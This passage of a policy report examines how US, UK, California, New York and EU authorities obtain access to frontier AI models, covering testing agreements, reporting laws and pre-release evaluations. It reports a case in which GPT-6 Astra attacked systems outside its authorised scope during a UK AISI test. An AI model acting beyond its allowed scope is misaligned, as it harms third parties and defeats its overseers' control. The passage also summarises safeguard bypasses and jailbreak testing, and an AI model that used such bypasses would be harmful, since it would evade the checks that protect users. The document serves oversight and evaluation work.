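The announcements do not state how long the agreements last or how either side can leave. This matters most just before a controversial release, when a developer might withdraw from testing to avoid bad results. A notice period longer than a normal round of tests would prevent that, because the developer would have to keep cooperating on the model in question. NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to respond to advances in AI, which could mean either that CAISI can ask for more or that both sides can easily change the terms.

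### Whether a court could enforce them

Governments and companies often call an arrangement a "memorandum of understanding" when they don't want a court to enforce it. The title alone doesn't decide whether it is enforceable. American and English courts generally ask whether the two sides meant to be legally bound and whether the terms are definite enough for a judge to apply.

Britain's memorandum with OpenAI describes itself as "voluntary, not legally binding", so a court would almost certainly refuse to order OpenAI to hand over a model under it. The memorandum does not affect any binding agreements between the two sides, so a separate contract on confidentiality, for example, could still be enforceable.

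It is harder to tell whether the American agreements are binding without their text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* called the 2024 memoranda voluntary and contrasted them with a Californian bill that would have imposed penalties. Some clauses may still be binding, most plausibly those that protect a company's secrets. The duty to give access is less likely to be binding, because a judge would struggle to apply a phrase such as "major new models" unless the agreement defined it.

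Winning such a case would not help officials much, because the court could at most give them the model to test, and the developer would still decide whether to release it. A lawsuit would also probably take longer than the few weeks before a launch. The government's side of the agreements is insecure too, since CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and no bill to provide it had passed. In practice, the agreements depend on both sides wanting to continue them.

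### The briefings on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their systems.

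Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. An unnamed company official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities before any external release. Those briefed included staff of CAISI and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also confirmed that the administration had been told about the model. All these accounts come from the company, and none includes the slides, the test results or a list of attendees.

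The date of the briefings is also uncertain. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed officials before launching Project Glasswing, its partner programme. But many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then. If Anthropic briefed officials before any outsider had access, the officials had several weeks to prepare. If it briefed them only shortly before the announcement, some private companies may have had the model first. Anthropic had also accidentally leaked a blog post about Mythos two weeks before the launch, so officials could have learned about the model from the press by late March.

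Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke by phone with the heads of leading technology companies about AI safety about a week before the launch, heise online reported in *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials asked Anthropic to limit the release. Anthropic seems to have made that decision itself and told officials about it.

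Not every agency could check what it had heard in the briefings. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether officials had accepted. CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants, still had no access two weeks after the announcement, although some other agencies were using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was one of them. British agencies had access through UK AISI. CISA received full access only around June, roughly two months after the announcement, and even then it had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

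It is also not publicly known whether the briefings covered individual software flaws. Officials who hear only that a model has found thousands of flaws cannot tell a power company which of its systems to repair. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details beforehand. Anthropic had some reason to be careful about sharing the full list, even with the government. American agencies stockpile flaws for their own hacking operations, as Nextgov/FCW pointed out, so an agency that received the list might have wanted to leave some of them unfixed.

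A briefing also informs only the people who attend. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). An official offered a briefing can make it more useful by asking for a written deployment plan, the underlying test reports and a promise of an update if the company changes the model or its release plan.

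### Why developers cooperate

Developers get some technical help in return for access. UK AISI says its work with them is intended partly "to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems" (quoted in Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that government testers working with Anthropic found that a user could get past safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and that Anthropic fixed the problem. Developers have less reason to give access for this help when the agency lacks skilled staff, delivers its results too late to use, or does work that private firms can also do. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to three such firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Government testers are hardest to replace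 where the work requires classified knowledge, so an agency with few staff has good reason to concentrate on that work.

Cooperation also improves a company's reputation. Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part "signals responsibility and cooperation with government", and that it also increases demand for security products by drawing attention to the dangers. The companies may also gain some influence over what the government comes to regard as safe AI. But reputation is a weak motive when outsiders can't see whether a company keeps its promises, as with the unpublished agreements. Competitive pressure can also outweigh concern for reputation. Days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google explained its wider rollout by saying it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people "asap".

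Governments are also large customers. The British memorandum covers both security research and plans to use OpenAI's products in public services, and ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that the civil service would have tools from the three most prominent AI developers. The memorandum does not affect future procurement decisions, but a company hoping to win contracts will still want to be on good terms with the government.

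Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests that this motive has limits. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March, and the White House ordered agencies to phase out its tools. A judge blocked the designation while the case continued. Anthropic still briefed officials about Mythos and renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, so it was evidently willing to cooperate with a government that was trying to stop buying from it. It may have hoped to win the business back. By mid-April, it and the White House were discussing the use of Mythos in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Government purchasing gives officials less influence over a company that objects to the terms of sale or earns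 most of its money elsewhere.

Finally, developers may cooperate to avoid stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2024 memoranda became public just as California's legislature sent SB 1047, an AI safety bill with penalties, to the governor. SC Media reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which TechRepublic read as criticism of the bill. The May 2026 announcement came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of new models. The timing suggests a connection, but companies and agencies probably need more than a day to negotiate an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept working with the centre after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so that bill cannot have been their only reason for cooperating.

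Developers probably have less reason to cooperate voluntarily when a threatened law stops looking likely. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, promised to "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next month without first giving it to UK AISI. One case can't show that the delay influenced Google, but a developer in its position had little reason to expect a penalty.

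A government can also use its existing powers to apply pressure. In June 2026, after the restrictions on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved. It did so at the administration's request, according to Fortune (2026).

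## Reporting laws that carry no veto

A reporting law requires a developer to give officials certain information by a deadline, with a penalty if it doesn't. The developer can't opt out, as it could with a voluntary arrangement, but it still decides whether and when to release the model. The US federal government had such a rule for about a year. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting laws now, and Congress is considering a national one.

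### The federal rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if it had safeguards against such uses. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence.

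Companies could not easily apply this definition to a model they had not yet trained, so the order used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations until Commerce chose another test. It also required anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days, but real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, so a covered run would take several weeks. Officials would therefore have had a list of the places where someone could train a covered model fairly quickly, even if nobody had reported a training run. The list would have missed training distributed across data centres, because the cluster threshold applied to machines in a single data centre.

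The order required developers to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests.

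None of these reports had a deadline tied to release. Because the reports covered planned training, Commerce could in principle learn about a model months before it existed, earlier than any of the later American laws provide for. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking.

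Commerce began requiring reports from developers in early 2024. A company that wilfully refused to supply information risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation with quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement on his first day in office, in January 2025. The companies' answers were confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much officials learned from them. The requirement's main weakness was that it depended on an order the next president could revoke.

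### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. By the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report giving the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outsiders took part in those assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

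Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so this law might not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service stole its weights. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

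New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. The main difference is that developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits starting in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's published claims with its internal records, which a state office that receives only a summary cannot do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups all three state laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

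These laws would have made some of the evasions described above harder. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 just by saying it was not a frontier model, because California defines frontier models by a threshold of training computation. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above that threshold, Google would have had to publish a report on the day of release. California does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, but Google would have struggled to show that an "experimental" release to the general public met that exception.

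The state laws are much less useful to an official who needs time before a release. A developer can publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, which leaves no time for outside testing. The quarterly summaries may arrive earlier, but Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models the summaries must contain. A company could describe the risks of its internal use in general terms without mentioning that a new model was coming.

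### Notification and model reports in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider's two weeks to notify the Commission can start before training ends, because developers reserve computers long before a large run and often know that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before it is finished. The provider has to show that the model meets the test, but doesn't have to give a release date.

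The Act also requires providers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

A signatory gives the EU AI Office a safety and security model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company examined, the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing the model. In some cases the company can supply an interim version by that date and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues find that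 the Code, like SB 53, does not specify which details of internal use the report should include.

Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European office would therefore learn of a theft that California's law doesn't require companies to report.

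### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers send the Commission notifications and model reports without being asked. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to act when these are late, incomplete or alarming. It can demand documents and further information from the provider. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model through, for example, an API or its source code.

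The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses to provide information or access, or to take a required measure, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

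The Commission's power to remove a model from the market is a kind of veto, but not a licence. A provider that has sent its model report to the AI Office and heard nothing may release the model, whereas a drug manufacturer must wait for approval. To remove the model, the Commission has to find a problem, gather evidence and make a decision while customers are already using it. The power can still affect a launch without being used, because a developer may delay a European release to avoid an investigation. The California and New York laws are further from a licence, since officials can punish a failure to report but cannot use these laws to withdraw a model they think is dangerous.

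### What each authority would know about one release

Governments learn little in advance from these laws, as the invented release calendar used earlier shows. Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model on 1 December 2026, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Its staff start using the model on 6 December, and the company releases it to the public in the United States and the EU on 1 March 2027, this time without a limited preview. The company has signed the European Code and sends the states its summaries of internal use at the end of each quarter. On 10 March, the model carries out a cyberattack without human supervision, destroying power-grid equipment worth $2 billion but injuring nobody. The company finds out the same day.

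| Authority | 30 January, 30 days before | 1 March, day of release | 31 March, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The December summary of internal-use risks, which may not name the model | The public transparency report | The incident report, due by 25 March, and a new quarterly summary |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Nothing specific to the model | The public transparency report | The incident report, due by 13 March, and a first quarterly summary |
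| European Commission | That the model exists and passes the compute threshold | The model report, or an interim version | The full report, due by 22 March, and the incident report, due by 12 March |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Only what the developer has volunteered | The same, plus anything published | The same, plus anything published or passed on by other authorities |

Illinois's audits would start too late for this release. A month before the release, only the Commission is certain to know that the model exists, and even it may not know when the model will be released. No law in the table guarantees any authority a test result by then, so American and British officials who want to test the model before its release still need the developer's agreement.

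California's deadline is also 13 days later than the Commission's, which is a long time if the same flaw in the model allows a second attack. A company would probably tell everyone sooner after an attack this large, but the deadline matters more for a smaller or more embarrassing failure.

A limited preview could make the transparency report due earlier. Under California law, a developer deploys a model when it gives a third party access for use, so a preview on 30 January would normally make the report due that day. If the developer could show that its partners' main purpose was to evaluate the model, the report could wait until 1 March.

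### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been working on a federal reporting law since 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI compares the draft's reporting duties to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, became H.R. 9925 on 23 July and went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

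As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report by the day of deployment; report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
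| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; report internal-use risks every three months |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

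The spending test would cover companies that invest heavily before they earn much. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be a large developer here but not in California. A laboratory that sold nothing would avoid the upper tiers however much it spent, because those tiers require a company to meet both the revenue and spending tests.

A company that breaks the reporting rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation lasts, so a transparency report 22 days late could cost it up to $22 million. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer that shares a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing its transparency report, but Commerce must receive the report by the day the partners get the model. In the example above, Commerce would also receive the quarterly summaries,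 but like California, it would have no right to a deployment plan a month in advance.

Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by Commerce, would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. They could see unredacted records and interview staff, and would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. If one decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

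Section 8 of the bill would then let the Secretary do more than any state official can, by issuing emergency orders that suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose several weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

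The FRONTIER Act is a reporting law with an emergency veto. It would still let a developer release a model without permission. Its registration requirement resembles a licence in that a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. However, the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the bill gives officials no grounds to reject it for safety reasons.

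Section 8 would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect. This might include an informal request to postpone a launch, if it came with a credible threat. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy.

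The bill would also weaken over time because Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, Commerce would need a new law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### The dispute over state law

The bill as introduced would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

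The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could apply to the three frontier laws. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no time limit.

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a December panel that differing definitions and requirements create uncertainty and cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's assumptions,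 and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state AI laws alone. The three frontier laws apply to few small businesses, and a company could meet all their incident deadlines by following the shortest. Audits would be a more serious cost if several states each required one under a different standard.

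Opponents object that Congress would stop states from acting before showing that it will keep its own law up to date. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation) and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also rejected the draft's limits on states.

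The July text could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The ban on state rules has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. For up to six months, a developer might have no enforceable duty to report an incident to either a state or the federal government. A clause keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began would close the gap.

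On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

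Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that a floor raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. The comparison is harder if a state requires a fuller report but allows more time, or requires broader audits but less often. Unless the final text names someone to decide, developers and states would probably have to settle such cases in court.

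Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must start again in the next one, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Those majorities are short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, so developers must still comply with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January.

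## Testing a model before its release

When a developer agrees to a pre-release test, what officials learn depends on which version of the model they receive, how long they have it and how often they can run it.

### One test from start to finish

CAISI and UK AISI, then called the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. They published their procedure in unusual detail (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

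The US and UK AI safety institutes tested how well OpenAI's o1 could carry out cyberattacks, help with biological research, and develop software and AI systems. They did not publish a test of its safeguards, although they had published one for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet six weeks earlier (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The o1 version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, so attacking its safeguards would have revealed little about the public version's safeguards.

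The institutes had "a limited period of access" to the early version of o1 and did not specify its length. The model often made mistakes when it used tools or formatted its output, so staff had to adapt their agent, the software that lets a model act on a computer. A badly designed agent can make a capable model look weak. The agent sends the model a task and a record of the steps so far, runs the command the model proposes on an isolated machine, and adds the result to the record.

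*Choosing tasks.* The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from hacking competitions, in which a contestant proves success by retrieving hidden text. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. A model is less likely to have seen the solution to a private challenge during training, but outsiders can't check such a challenge for errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar objection to the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

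Before running the full set of tests, staff tried practice tasks and corrected the faults they found in their own setup. They found more faults after the full run, so they returned to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. The American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of its 40 challenges and limited each attempt to 100 messages. Experts from the institute, CISA and the National Security Agency read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

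o1 solved 45% of the American challenges at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best earlier model. That is a lead of only four challenges, and each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points. If every attempt counts separately, the scores were 35% and 30%. On the British challenges for technical non-experts, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model 90%. Officials could reasonably conclude that o1 was not a large advance in hacking, at least in the version they had.

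The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. UK AISI announced the results on 18 December, 13 days after the release, according to the AI Security Institute's list of posts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 28 days. The developer could therefore act on the findings before the release, but customers could not consider them until the results were announced.

*Retesting after fixes.* The published procedure for testing o1 ends with the report. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a longer process that UK AISI and OpenAI used in 2025. Testers attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. Officials need this second round to know whether the developer's changes worked.

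### Levels of access

Testers can use a model as any customer would, or the developer can give them much more.

| Access | What testers can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the product | Whether the model can do the things it refuses to do |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Whether a user of the public version could get the same help |
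| Internal records | How the safeguards work and why they miss an attack | Whether an attacker without the records could find the same weakness |
| Weights | How further training changes the model, and what its internal calculations reveal | How well the developer's filters and monitoring would protect the product |

The first two levels are most useful together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company gave testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to get past each additional safeguard. They could also use the unprotected version to judge how harmful the answers were.

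Testers can find weaknesses faster with access to a developer's internal records. Anthropic gave testers the scores that its classifiers assigned to their attempts, so they could see which changes brought an attack closer to success. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor its products, and also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers don't have this help, so a weakness that testers find this way may be hard to exploit in practice. If testers find nothing even with the help, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than a failed attack through the public interface.

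Neither company listed model weights among what it provided. Testers with the weights could run a model on government computers and retrain it, but their copy would need protection against theft. Testers don't need the developer's permission if the weights are already public. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training. Testers who could use such a model only through a website could not have retrained it to check.

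An official who can't get every level of access should choose a version without safeguards if the goal is to warn the operators of vulnerable computer systems, or the customers' version if the goal is to advise on whether the product is ready.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed in 2025

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and used that access to learn how the system worked. It later tested the released product and found two security weaknesses. At first its staff thought nobody could exploit them. They then built an attack that combined the weaknesses with a way of misleading the model, and it succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI's report.

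This is a good result for government testing, but only partly for testing before release, because CAISI attacked the product once it was public. Early access still helped by giving the team time to study the design.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, and focused on requests about biological weapons. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product's settings, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. According to OpenAI, by the end UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and developing those techniques set off many warnings. An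 ordinary user who set off that many would probably have lost their account.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, including some for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. One attack led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards, because a narrow fix would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during the most important periods.

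The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in reporting success. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does confirm that both gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI's wider results support a modest version of the companies' claims. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. But the testers got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

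### The 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

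UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The test networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

UK AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra, run before the public release, examined the model's conduct as well as its ability. UK AISI gave the model security tasks in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and watched for attacks on systems outside the agreed scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked permission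 first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The vague reply makes those runs hard to interpret, but the model still attacked occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes the model as better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. UK AISI published nearly the opposite comparison on 28 September. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise without its usual filters. Officials who had only the company's tests would not have known about the worse behaviour in the hacking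 exercise.

UK AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a better protected company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Results published on 1 December showed that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public by then, solved it in all 11 runs it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A setup error gave the models better initial access than UK AISI had intended, so the test did not show that they could break in from outside.

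CAISI has published less about its recent work. NIST's May 2026 announcement gives a total of more than 40 evaluations, but not how many took place before a release, how long they lasted or how many led to changes. CAISI has good reason to keep classified results secret, but it could still publish how many tests it ran before and after release and how long it typically had access. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the agreements give CAISI enough time.

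### How much ten runs can show

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so its score in a small test depends partly on luck. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. A 95% confidence interval leaves out the true success rates that would make this result very surprising. If the true rate were 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests. If it were 65.2%, the model would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them. The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, so ten runs can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in 15 attempts from one that succeeds almost two times in three.

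| Test | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No successes, any task | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

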